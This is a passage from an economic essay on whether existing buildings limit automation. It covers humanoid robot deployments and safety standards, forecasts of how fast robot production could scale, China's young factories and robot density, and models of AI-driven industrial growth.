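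NEO's price matters more than its speed, because it can work while everyone is out. At $499 a month, it costs about as much as a human cleaner who works four hours a week at $30 an hour. Premise 5 depends on whether NEO does more useful work than that cleaner, and in late 2025 it clearly did not. Better software could change that without any changes to houses.

### Work that leaves the house

The most successful domestic machines have been ones that stay in one place. A washing machine or dishwasher needs a standard gap under the counter, a pipe and a socket, and people install them in houses much older than the machines. Owners could likewise install a kitchen designed for a robot when they replace the old one, which usually happens several times in the life of a house.

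Other chores can move to buildings that suit automation better. In the early twentieth century many American families sent their washing to commercial laundries. Electric washing machines later brought most of it home again, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Cooking, by contrast, has been moving out of the home. Restaurants and other outlets now take more than half of US food spending, up from about a third in 1970, though this overstates their share of meals because their prices include cooking and service. An automated central kitchen or laundry raises the same questions as any other factory, whatever the age of the customer's house.

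Cleaning a bathroom and helping someone out of bed cannot be sent out of the home. Care can be centralised only by moving the person, and most people would rather stay at home. Even in nursing homes, where the building is easier to adapt, robots have not clearly reduced the need for staff. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than similar ones without, mostly on flexible contracts.

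## Robots designed to work in buildings as they are

Premise 5 of the argument about buildings is that no machine can do the work well enough in sites as they are. But a robot that needs no change to the walls or floor can still be expensive to introduce, so a test of premise 5 has to include costs other than changes to the building.

### A test for drop-in robots

A robot's owner may face four kinds of cost beyond the price of the robot. The site may need chargers, a better wireless network or a fence. Engineers may have to connect the robot to the order system and teach it each task. Safety rules may require the owner to keep people away from it. Somebody also has to clear jams and restart it. A robot is drop-in to the extent that these costs are small compared with its price.

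The engineering around a conventional robot arm often costs more than the arm. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins called totes. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reported that a customer would pay about $200,000 for the newest Digit and $20,000 to deploy it. Deployment therefore adds only about a tenth to the price, though this leaves out the time that the customer's own staff spend on networks and safety reviews.

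| Machine | Changes to the site | Software | Safety | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots that carry goods | Smooth floor, chargers, wireless network | Map of the building, link to the order system | Scanners stop the robot near people | Pickers, and someone to clear blocked routes |
| Mobile manipulators (an arm on a wheeled base) | The same, and often a conveyor within reach | Also a way to recognise and grip each kind of item | People stay clear while the arm works | Someone to pick up dropped goods |
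| Humanoids | Chargers and usually a separate zone | Training for each task | Mostly separation from people | Someone to reset the robot |

Among mobile robots, those that follow pickers come closest to working in a building as it is. Robots that bring whole shelves to the worker save more walking, but the owner has to replace the fixed racks with movable shelves and, with older models, keep people out of the area where the robots drive.

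Some mobile manipulators suit existing buildings because of where they work. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads boxes from truck trailers, which are much the same at old and new warehouses, and nobody else needs to be in the trailer. The logistics company DHL has reported rates of up to 700 boxes an hour, and in 2025 it agreed to take 1,000 more Boston Dynamics robots.

### What humanoids do in factories and warehouses

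Companies have announced many humanoid deployments but published few results. The table lists the main deployments with published figures. The figures for GXO, a logistics company, and for the seat-belt trial come from Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The BMW body shop figures come from Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and Assembly Magazine (2025). The Xiaomi figures come from 설's Korean news report *車공장이 휴머노이드 훈련장으로…완성차업계 '피지컬 AI' 경쟁* (2026).

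| Site | Task | Robots | Speed | Errors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXO warehouse, Georgia | Move totes from mobile robots to a conveyor | 3 | Not published | About 98% accuracy while on task | Paid work since 2024 |
| BMW body shop, South Carolina | Load sheet metal for welding | 2 | Target: 84 seconds a cycle | Target: over 99% of loads correct | Pilot, finished in 2025 |
| BMW logistics, same plant | Sort parts into trolleys | Not published | Slower than people | Not published | Test, from 2026 |
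| Xiaomi car plant, China | Fasten nuts | Not published | Not published | Success rate rose from about 90% to 98% | Four-month trial in its own factory |
| Seat-belt parts, China | Handle components | Not published | 12.9 seconds a cycle, down from 18 | None in 2,283 tasks | Eight-hour trial |

Every figure comes from a company that makes or uses the robots, and no outside tester has checked them.

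GXO's site has the longest record of paid work. By November 2025, about 17 months after GXO signed a commercial contract, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. That is roughly 270 totes per working day, which a person moving one every ten seconds would finish in 45 minutes. The total shows how little work the robots have replaced, but not how fast they can go, because they may have spent much of their time waiting for totes and GXO may not have had all three from the start.

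At 98% accuracy, a robot handling 300 totes an hour would fail six times an hour. If each failure took a minute to fix, the robot would take up a tenth of one person's time. Neither company has published how often a person has to step in.

At BMW, Figure AI's robot had to place three metal parts per cycle, each to within 5 millimetres. It placed 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which is about 30,000 cycles at an average of 150 seconds each, against a target of 84. Some of those hours may include testing or time when the line was stopped. Figure AI also set a goal of zero human interventions per shift but did not report how many occurred. The robot's forearm failed more often than any other component.

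BMW moved the next model, Figure 03, to a harder job. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, a press release from June 2026, described it taking unsorted parts and placing them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. In August the plant's head of logistics told the *New York Times* that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). UBTech, a Chinese maker, told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that its factory humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks.

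Electronics manufacturers have published less. Foxconn, which assembles servers and phones, said in late 2025 that it planned to have humanoid robots working in its Houston server plant within months.

The robots changed these sites very little, partly because the companies chose places that already suited them. At GXO's warehouse, mobile robots already brought the totes and a conveyor took them away (MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes the handover). The BMW Group wrote in February 2026 that it had picked its body shop because the shop was already highly automated, with transport robots delivering nearly all the parts. Even so, it had to involve its IT, safety, production and logistics departments early. Introducing the robots would probably be harder in a warehouse where people push carts between shelves.

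Agility's accounts are the best evidence on how much of this work customers pay for. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the company's filings, puts its 2025 net sales at $1.8 million. Most of that came from selling robots, and nearly two-thirds of it came from Agility's investors and other related parties. The line in the accounts that includes rentals came to $213,349, enough to rent one robot for about 25 months at the current rate. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total across nine sites, about as many as 32 full-time employees work in a year.

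Larger orders are conditional. In November 2026, GXO signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Agility has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots, but it comes from one related company and is subject to milestones. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expected one in a couple of years. So premise 5 still holds for humanoids in late 2026, although GXO's willingness to order more suggests it does not expect this to last.

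### Why most humanoids stay behind a fence

A safety fence removes much of the advantage of a robot meant to work in existing buildings, because it takes up floor space and keeps the robot from filling in wherever a person is missing. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, calls the fence the biggest obstacle to humanoids in real jobs, which is probably too strong given how slow the robots are.

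The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 and the United States adopts as ANSI/A3 R15.06. It requires the owner to assess the risks and choose how to control them, so a fence is not always necessary. The simplest control is a fence with a gate that stops the robot. Another is to limit the robot's force and speed so that a collision would not injure anyone, which suits a small arm on a bench but not a 284-pound machine carrying a 50-pound load.

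A third way is to have sensors stop the robot before a person can reach it. Safety engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres, or about five feet, a second. If the robot needs one second to detect someone and stop, it needs a separation of at least five feet, plus the distance it travels while stopping and an allowance for outstretched arms. In a ten-foot aisle with people walking through it, the robot would hardly move.

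Wheeled robots, which fall under a separate standard for driverless trucks, can use the same method more easily because they can cut power to their motors, brake and stand still. A two-legged robot that cuts power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It has to keep balancing to be safe, so its balance software becomes part of the safety system. An ISO group has been drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1.

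Designers have commonly had to show that a robot's safety functions would have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. Agility's Digit robots have worked less than a tenth of that in total, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and the company has to demonstrate safety through the design, with duplicate sensors and a separate safety controller. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, has such a controller, sensors that detect people, and lights and sounds that signal its movements. Agility plans to supply it to some customers in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally near the end of that year.

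An owner can also separate robots and people by time. If robots carry totes at night and people pick during the day, the warehouse doesn't need a fence inside it to keep them apart. This only works for jobs that can wait until night.

### Whether the human form is the right bet

Legs are less useful in a warehouse or car plant than in most places built for people, because the floors are flat and forklifts already drive everywhere. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are", and GM is testing robotic arms and hands without legs. At its Leipzig plant, BMW is trying a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels.

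Ben Armstrong, who runs the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, told the *New York Times* that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He thinks simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. The case for humanoids is better for tasks too small to justify a dedicated machine. If each task takes ten minutes of every hour, a robot that can do six of them is busy all the time. Such a robot needs flexible hands and quick training, but legs help only if it has to climb stairs to reach the tasks.

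Agility told the Senate Commerce Committee that before modern AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop each new robot application. Hands may be a harder problem than training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn real dexterity because human skill depends on a rich sense of touch, which the robots' makers mostly leave out. But people who have lost feeling in their fingers can still do a lot by watching their hands, so a robot without touch might manage most warehouse work and still fail at tasks such as plugging in a cable hidden behind a panel.

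*Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors the company had never aimed to copy people. Its robot, Digit, has birdlike legs and claw-like grippers. Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a more humanlike robot from Boston Dynamics, which it owns. Atlas would sort parts in Hyundai's Georgia factory from 2028 and assemble them from 2030, and Hyundai eventually plans to use 25,000 of the robots across its plants.

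The robot's shape matters less for premise 5 than the debate about it suggests. If a wheeled base with two arms becomes the dominant design, it will still work in most old warehouses and single-storey factories. Old multi-storey mills and houses would be the exceptions.

### How fast makers could supply them

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière call this trend anomalous because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They then assume that a leap in ability causes a surge in demand at the end of 2027, and use two methods to estimate how many robots factories could be making per year by the end of 2030.

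The first estimate is based on past cases in which war or another shock suddenly raised demand for tanks, fighter planes and drones. In those cases, the multiple by which production grew each year rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière assume that without such a shock, humanoid output in late 2027 would be roughly 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, which is a multiple of about 2.5 a year. Raising that multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5 for three years gives about 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year.

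The second way is to look at what could run short. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, even with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries, so new factories would add little output in the first year. The scarcest part is the reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other buyers took any. If reducer production were 10 to 30 times higher, the limit would be 5 million to 15 million.

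Putting these together, they think 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. They assume fairly simple hands, since a hand like the one on Tesla's Optimus robot, with about 50 actuators, could triple the number of reducers per robot. They leave out robots that build robots and AI that runs the expansion, both of which would speed up production growth.

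In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd reached an estimate a hundred times larger, based on the weight of cars produced worldwide. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If they converted their plants to make 80-kilogram robots and lost half their capacity in the switch, they could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years.

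Weight is a poor guide to how hard a thing is to make, and Todd says some other part might turn out to be the bottleneck. Epoch AI's figures suggest it could be planetary reducers, since a billion humanoids would need about 6 billion of them a year, 2,000 times what the world makes now. In Todd's slower case, car factories can't be converted and output only doubles every year, so getting from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past.

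Both forecasts depend on robots that are good enough to cause the surge. Agility's plan, which is not based on a surge, is to have about 7,000 of its newest robots in use by 2030. If the surge does come, one or two years of output at even Epoch AI's lower range would match the roughly three million Americans who work as hand labourers and material movers, although many other buyers would be competing for the robots. Replacing the country's warehouses at the usual rate, by contrast, would take many decades.

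### The old warehouse with robots in it

In the earlier example of the scrapping rule, the old warehouse with 300 workers cost $15 million a year, and the new one with 100 workers cost $10 million, including its capital charge. Now suppose the owner keeps the old building and brings in robots that replace 200 of the workers.

| Robots in the old warehouse | Cost of each robot per year | Number of robots | Total running cost |
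|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | $15.0 million |
| Digit at its 2026 rental price, one per worker | $102,000 | 200 | $25.4 million |
| The same, with each robot covering two shifts | $102,000 | 100 | $15.2 million |
| Agility's cost if it built 10,000 a year | $24,000 | 200 | $9.8 million |
| A cheap robot as fast as a person | $10,000 | 200 | $7.0 million |
| A cheap robot half as fast as a person | $10,000 | 400 | $9.0 million |

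At today's rental price, the robots at best break even for the owner. Sankar likewise found that a Digit matches the cost of a warehouse worker only if it runs for about 330 hours a month, or two shifts. The fourth row shows Agility's own cost targets spread over a robot's five-year life, excluding profit.

The robots are a better choice than the new building if each costs less than $25,000 a year. Todd expects a humanoid to cost about $10,000 to make once production is a thousand times larger, assuming each doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth. If a $10,000 robot lasts three years and needs a third of its price in maintenance each year, it costs about $7,000 a year including electricity, even if it runs nonstop. Todd put the cost of running the AI at up to $10 an hour at first. At $10 an hour, one daytime shift would add $20,000 a year and make the new building the better choice again,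 but he expects the AI cost to fall about threefold every year.

With good drop-in robots, the argument that buildings limit automation would no longer hold, and owners would have a reason to keep their existing buildings. The new warehouse could use the same robots. If they replaced two-thirds of its 100 workers, it would cost about $7.3 million a year, nearly the same as the old one with robots. It would still need fewer workers, human or robot, but that advantage shrinks as labor gets cheaper. If robots costing $10,000 a year each did all the work, the old site would need 300 of them and the new one 100. The new design would then save $2 million a year, which at a 10% annual capital charge would justify spending $20 million on it, compared with savings of $10 million a year and justified spending of $100 million when people did the work.

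A redesigned site can save space as well as labour. Digit 5 can reach a little over seven feet, which covers the first rack level and the bottom of the second, so the upper half of a 24-foot warehouse still needs lift trucks. The aisles also have to stay wide enough for robots to pass each other. If a purpose-built site stores twice as much, as Walmart says its new centres do, a firm that would otherwise rent another 500,000 square feet at, say, $9 a square foot per year saves $4.5 million a year in rent, regardless of the price of robots like Digit.

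The old site is also slower, because a robot that takes over a picker's job has to cover the same long distances between shelves. The owner can add robots to handle more orders, but eventually they will queue in the same aisles. While 100 people still work there, the owner also has to light and heat the building, keep its exits clear and hold the robots to speeds that are safe around people, most of which would be unnecessary at a site with nobody inside.

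So the old building is best suited to the work already done there. A firm that needs to handle twice as many orders has to find more space, with or without robots. It would then be comparing two new sites, and the one designed for machines would need less land and floor space.

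## New factories in China and the advantage of building late

In several Chinese industries, firms have already added new sites fast enough to outweigh the old ones, contrary to premise 6. China made about 128 million tonnes of steel in 2000 and just over a billion in 2024, so the mills of 2000, running at the same rate, would have supplied only about an eighth of the 2024 total. Production of motor vehicles rose from about 2 million to 31 million over the same years. This growth did not require demolishing old factories. But new factories speed up automation only if firms fill them with machines, and China's factories still employ more than 100 million people.

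### Why starting late might help

Economists usually credit the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron with the idea that latecomers have an advantage. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) agreed only broadly with Marx that industrial countries show less developed ones their own future, because he thought a latecomer could skip stages by borrowing technology that the leaders had developed piece by piece. German blast furnaces, for example, soon became better than English ones, and by the early twentieth century those in southern Russia, which was poorer still, were overtaking Germany's.

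Gerschenkron also expected latecomers to build large plants with a lot of machinery even where wages were low, because reliable factory workers were scarce. Private investors could seldom pay for such plants, so banks financed many of them in Germany and the state did so in Russia.

In vintage capital theory, if each plant keeps the technology of the year it opened, a country that opened most of its plants in the last fifteen years has better plants on average than one that opened them over the last sixty. It also has few old plants that would stay open because they still cover their operating costs.

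An old plant is a handicap only when it keeps a new one from opening or when new equipment has to fit in with old. Otherwise, a country with one old steel mill and one new mill makes more steel than a country with only the new one. Thorstein Veblen described in 1915 how British railways kept their small goods wagons because larger ones would have needed new track, terminals and loading equipment.

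The opposing view is that experience and nearby suppliers favour the countries that industrialised first. A new plant has to build up experience that an old one already has, as in Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification, and it may have to import parts that its rivals can buy locally. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon combined this view with the advantage of starting late in a 1993 model. The leading country's experience with an old technology makes a new one look unprofitable there at first, while a country with lower wages and less experience adopts it and can eventually overtake. In the model, experience keeps the leader ahead when improvements are small but can cause it to fall behind when a large one arrives.

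### How new China's factories are

Chinese construction firms have recently completed roughly half a billion square metres of factory buildings a year, according to official statistics. That is about as much floor space as Prologis counted in all modern logistics buildings in the United States. Investment of all kinds is about 40% of GDP in China and a little over 20% in the United States.

If a stock of factories has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the turnover formula puts its average age at roughly one divided by the sum of the growth and retirement rates. With 8% growth, close to that of Chinese steel output since 2000, and 3% retirement, the average factory is about 9 years old. With 1% growth and 1.2% retirement, it is about 45, not far from JLL's figure of 51 for American manufacturing buildings. The Chinese rates are assumptions, and some firms added capacity at old sites,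 but Chinese factories are probably much younger than American ones.

### Robots in total and per worker

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation is a trade association, and its count covers mainly robot arms and excludes the mobile robots that move goods around warehouses. China had 2,027,000 robots in use at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). Electronics (96,400), cars (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700) accounted for 72% of the 2025 installations, by the figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

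A statistical revision has sharply lowered China's reported number of robots per worker, and with it the country's world rank. *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density IFR reports*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), ranked China third in the world in 2023, assuming about 37 million manufacturing workers. For 2024, the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gave China 567 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR then adopted updated Chinese employment data and cut the 2024 figure to 166, according to its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. With 2,027,000 robots in China, the revised figure implies about 122 million workers. Claims that Chinese factories are more automated than German ones mostly date from before this revision.

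The next table compares China with four countries that industrialised earlier. The densities are from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, a Spanish report on the federation's latest figures. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by dividing 2025 installations by the numbers of workers and robots implied by the federation's 2024 data.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Installed per 10,000 workers | Installed as a share of robots already in use |
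|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | about 90 | 8% |
| Germany | 469 | just under 25,000 | about 40 | 9% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 | about 36 | 8% |
| United States | 323 | almost 38,500 | about 30 | 10% |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | about 29 | 17% |

China installs about as many robots per worker as the United States and fewer than Germany or Japan, so its lead in total installations comes from the size of its workforce. But its robots are newer, and their number is growing much faster. Robot density rose by 147% in China between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America. If every country kept up its 2025 pace, China's density would pass that of the United States in about five years and Germany's in about eight.

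The Korean figure needs some caution, because it was 1,220 a year earlier. If the workforce held steady, a fall that large would mean Korean factories had retired about 80,000 robots in a year while installing 30,000. A change in how the figure was calculated is more likely.

The number of robots per worker also understates how much China uses robots relative to its output. China has about five times as many robots as America and roughly one and a half times the manufacturing output in dollars, so it uses around three times as many robots per dollar of output. American factories get more output from each worker in other ways, including specialised machines that do not count as robots.

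### Two automated plants

Changying Precision, which makes phone parts in Dongguan in southern China, became a well-known example of factory automation in 2015. Chinese press reports said that a factory had gone from 650 workers to 60 people and 60 robot arms, that monthly output per person had risen from 8,000 pieces to 21,000, and that the share of defective parts had fallen from 25% to under 5%. Multiplying workers by output per worker gives 5.2 million pieces a month before and about 1.3 million after, so either total output fell by three-quarters or the two sets of figures describe different parts of the factory. The figures therefore do not support the usual account that robots did the work of 590 people.

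Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is much larger and better documented. It opened in 2019 on empty land and delivered about 950,000 cars in 2023 with roughly 20,000 employees, or about 47 cars per employee. Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, occupies a factory that General Motors opened in 1962. It made about 560,000 cars in 2023 with somewhat more than 20,000 employees, or about 25 per employee.

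Tesla's Shanghai plant is newer and has a better layout than Fremont, but that may explain only part of the gap between them. In 2023 Fremont also made slow-selling luxury models and employed people on work other than assembly. The Shanghai plant buys more than 95% of its parts from suppliers in China, so workers at other companies may do jobs that Tesla's own employees do in California. If so, part of Shanghai's advantage comes from its suppliers. Opponents of the latecomer theory would expect suppliers to favour the older industrial country, but in electric cars China now has the most experience.

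### What robot use follows

China has the lowest robot density of the five countries, but it would have the highest if new buildings were the main cause of automation. South Korea has the highest, which the federation attributes to the country's large electronics and car industries, the two biggest buyers of robots almost everywhere. Korea has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019. At that rate it would install 372,000 in 12 years, which is how long the federation assumes a robot lasts. Korea has close to that many robots, so most of its new ones are probably replacing old ones, which they can do in the same buildings.

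Labour costs also explain a good deal of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in a 2022 study that differences in how fast workforces were ageing accounted for about 35% of it. They argue that a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most factory work, makes machines worth more. Korea, Germany and Japan have all aged quickly, and the federation expects ageing to keep raising demand in China.

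Chinese factory pay is still about a fifth of the American level, which ought to make robots less attractive. In 2023 Robert Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, estimated that Chinese manufacturers used 12 times as many robots as American ones after adjusting for wages. He used the old Chinese densities, which were more than three times too high. Correcting them would lower his ratio to roughly three or four. China would still have more robots than expected from its wages, and new factories may be one reason.

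Government policy is another possible reason, and the federation's president credits China's success to a national robotics strategy launched ten years ago. The strategy may have sustained the boom, but it cannot have started it, because China was already the largest buyer of robots by 2013, before the strategy existed. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a new five-year plan that puts robots at the centre of industrial policy.

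Local robot makers help as well, since they usually sell at lower prices. They supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025. But installations of foreign robots grew faster that year, by 27% against 15%, so demand is not only for cheap domestic machines. The United States has few large robot makers and still has a higher robot density than China. Demand also varies too much from year to year for buildings to explain it. Installations in China's food and drink industry rose by 86% in 2024 and then fell by 37%, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026).

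Statistics on robot sales do not distinguish between new and existing plants, but spending data suggest that many Chinese robots went into existing ones. "Technical renovation", the official term for upgrading existing plants, has made up around two-fifths of Chinese manufacturing investment in recent years. Dongguan set aside 200 million yuan a year from 2014 to subsidise firms that replaced workers with machines. By early 2017 the city counted more than 2,000 projects, which it said had let firms do without nearly 200,000 workers. Firms had a reason to exaggerate to get the subsidy, but most were established manufacturers that already had workers to replace.

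New investment is easily mistaken for new buildings, as in Brazil. The car industry there installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, while installations in the rest of the economy fell. The federation thinks investment by Chinese car makers most likely caused the increase. Two of them, BYD and Great Wall, started production in Brazil in 2025. BYD used the site of a former Ford factory, where it also put up new buildings, and Great Wall used a former Mercedes-Benz plant.

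### The American factory boom

The United States has recently built factories on a scale it had not seen for decades. Spending on manufacturing structures rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $124 billion in 2022, $202 billion in 2023 and $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). Rising construction prices account for some of the increase, but not most of it.

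Electronics plants, especially for computer chips, received most of the extra money. In 2023 economists at the US Treasury found that construction spending on plants for computers, electronics and electrical goods had nearly quadrupled since the start of 2022, while spending on most other types of factory had changed little. Battery factories also grew quickly. Congress had passed large subsidies for chips and clean energy in 2022.

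American firms installed about 35,000 robots in 2021, 39,600 in 2022 and almost 38,500 in 2025, an overall rise of about 10%, while spending on factory buildings rose by 169%. Part of the reason for the gap is that a plant under construction does not need robots yet. The federation expects the US to be one of the stronger markets through 2029, and thinks new factories in high-wage countries will add to demand.

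Robot counts also leave out much of the automation in a chip plant, where overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines with little human help. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, expected its first three plants in Arizona to cost more than $65 billion and employ about 6,000 people, or around $11 million a job, compared with less than $1 million a job for Ford's conversion in Louisville. But TSMC's plants in Taiwan are also highly automated, and chip making has needed few workers per dollar of equipment for decades. The boom moved American manufacturing towards industries that were already automated, which is different from automating the work of other factories. Comparing new battery plants with older American ones would be a better test, but the country had very few before the boom.

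### When China's factories grow old

China's factories are new because the country built so many so quickly, and their average age will rise if construction slows. In the earlier example, a stock growing by 8% a year has an average age of 9 years. If growth stopped and owners kept retiring 3% a year, the average would reach about 20 years after two decades and keep rising towards 33. China would then have the problem Veblen saw in Britain.

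Growth in Chinese manufacturing may already have slowed. Manufacturing investment rose by about 9% in 2024 and by less than 1% in 2025. Industry used only about 75% of its capacity in 2024, and factory prices fell from 2023 through 2025. Under the scrapping rule, overbuilding makes existing plants last longer, because low prices make a new plant harder to justify. Overbuilding can also lead the worst plants to close sooner. Between 2016 and 2018 the government ordered the closure of about 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity, partly by setting a minimum furnace size, so some mills closed because they were small rather than worn out.

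Overbuilding also leaves empty buildings that other firms can convert. Hyundai sold its first Beijing car plant, opened in 2002, to the Chinese company Li Auto, which refitted it to make electric cars. Since 2024 the government has also subsidised factories that replace old equipment, aiming to raise equipment investment by at least 25% between 2023 and 2027. The federation forecasts that China's robot market will grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029. If the forecast is right and factory building stays flat, a rising share of new robots will have to go into existing buildings.

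## How fast new capacity could outgrow the old buildings

Chinese steel output doubled about once every eight years between 2000 and 2024, and every new mill needed workers as well as furnaces. Premise 6 says that firms cannot add new sites fast enough to outweigh the old ones. The strongest argument against it is that if AI and robots can do every job, including building work, industry can grow as fast as it can copy itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made this argument for Forethought in 2025. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked it out industry by industry in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

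### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to begin with AI systems directing human workers, continue with robots replacing them, and end with machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Very small machines might copy themselves quickly, as small living things do. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first stage could raise output about tenfold. They assume that better instructions double each worker's output, that better-run firms triple it again, and that office workers moving into manual jobs double the workforce. The tripling is doubtful because it is based on the gap between the best firms and the average one, and part of that gap probably exists because the best firms have newer plants, which good advice cannot provide. Binder assumed that AI could close only about a third of a similar gap between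 plants, and estimated a gain of roughly 10%.

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar compared the value that US manufacturers add in a year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022 the ratio was about 48%, so the capital would have doubled in about two years if all of that added value had been new factories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling to take a year or less in factories that run day and night under better management.

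By one estimate, a humanoid robot that worked around the clock at twice the pace of an average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years of output. To double the number of robots in a year, firms would need new factories and would have to pay for them out of one year's output, making the factory's share of each robot's cost about ten times higher. Including this increase and the expense of building in a hurry raises the estimated payback time to between one and two years. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

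Davidson and Hadshar call their analysis a rough research note, and they end its appendix with a more cautious estimate, in which early doublings take a few years each.

### The self-reproduction rate

Binder's method starts from input-output tables, in which BEA records what every US industry buys from every other. For example, a steel mill buys ore, coal and electricity, a machine maker buys steel and electronics, and a builder buys concrete, steel and machinery. BEA also publishes figures on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

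The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with one product, which serves as material, machine and building alike. Its fastest possible growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

where *a* is the share of output that production uses up, *b* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose production uses up 40 cents of every dollar and needs a dollar of capital. That leaves 60 cents to invest. Replacing worn-out capital at 5% a year takes 5 cents, so capital grows at a rate of 0.55 a year and doubles in about 15 months.

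Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, plus robot makers and data centres. The solution gives the self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in more capital, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while robot making is only 1.4%. Structures account for about half of the capital, so the result depends on putting up new buildings extremely fast.

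The next table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 |
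| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder most often uses the doubling time of 1.2 years, for plants that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. The robots in this calculation cost $30,000 each and do the work of about four full-time people. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, so the result does not depend on very cheap robots. Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and today's hours, doubling takes about one year in France and 1.8 years in Germany.

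A construction lag is the time between committing resources to a building or machine and its first useful output. Binder assumes an average of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since builders use materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to a project of about a year. In an economy that could otherwise double in ten months, resources tied up in a two-year project miss more than one doubling. But an average lag of two years for structures only lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, if mining and fuel costs don't change.

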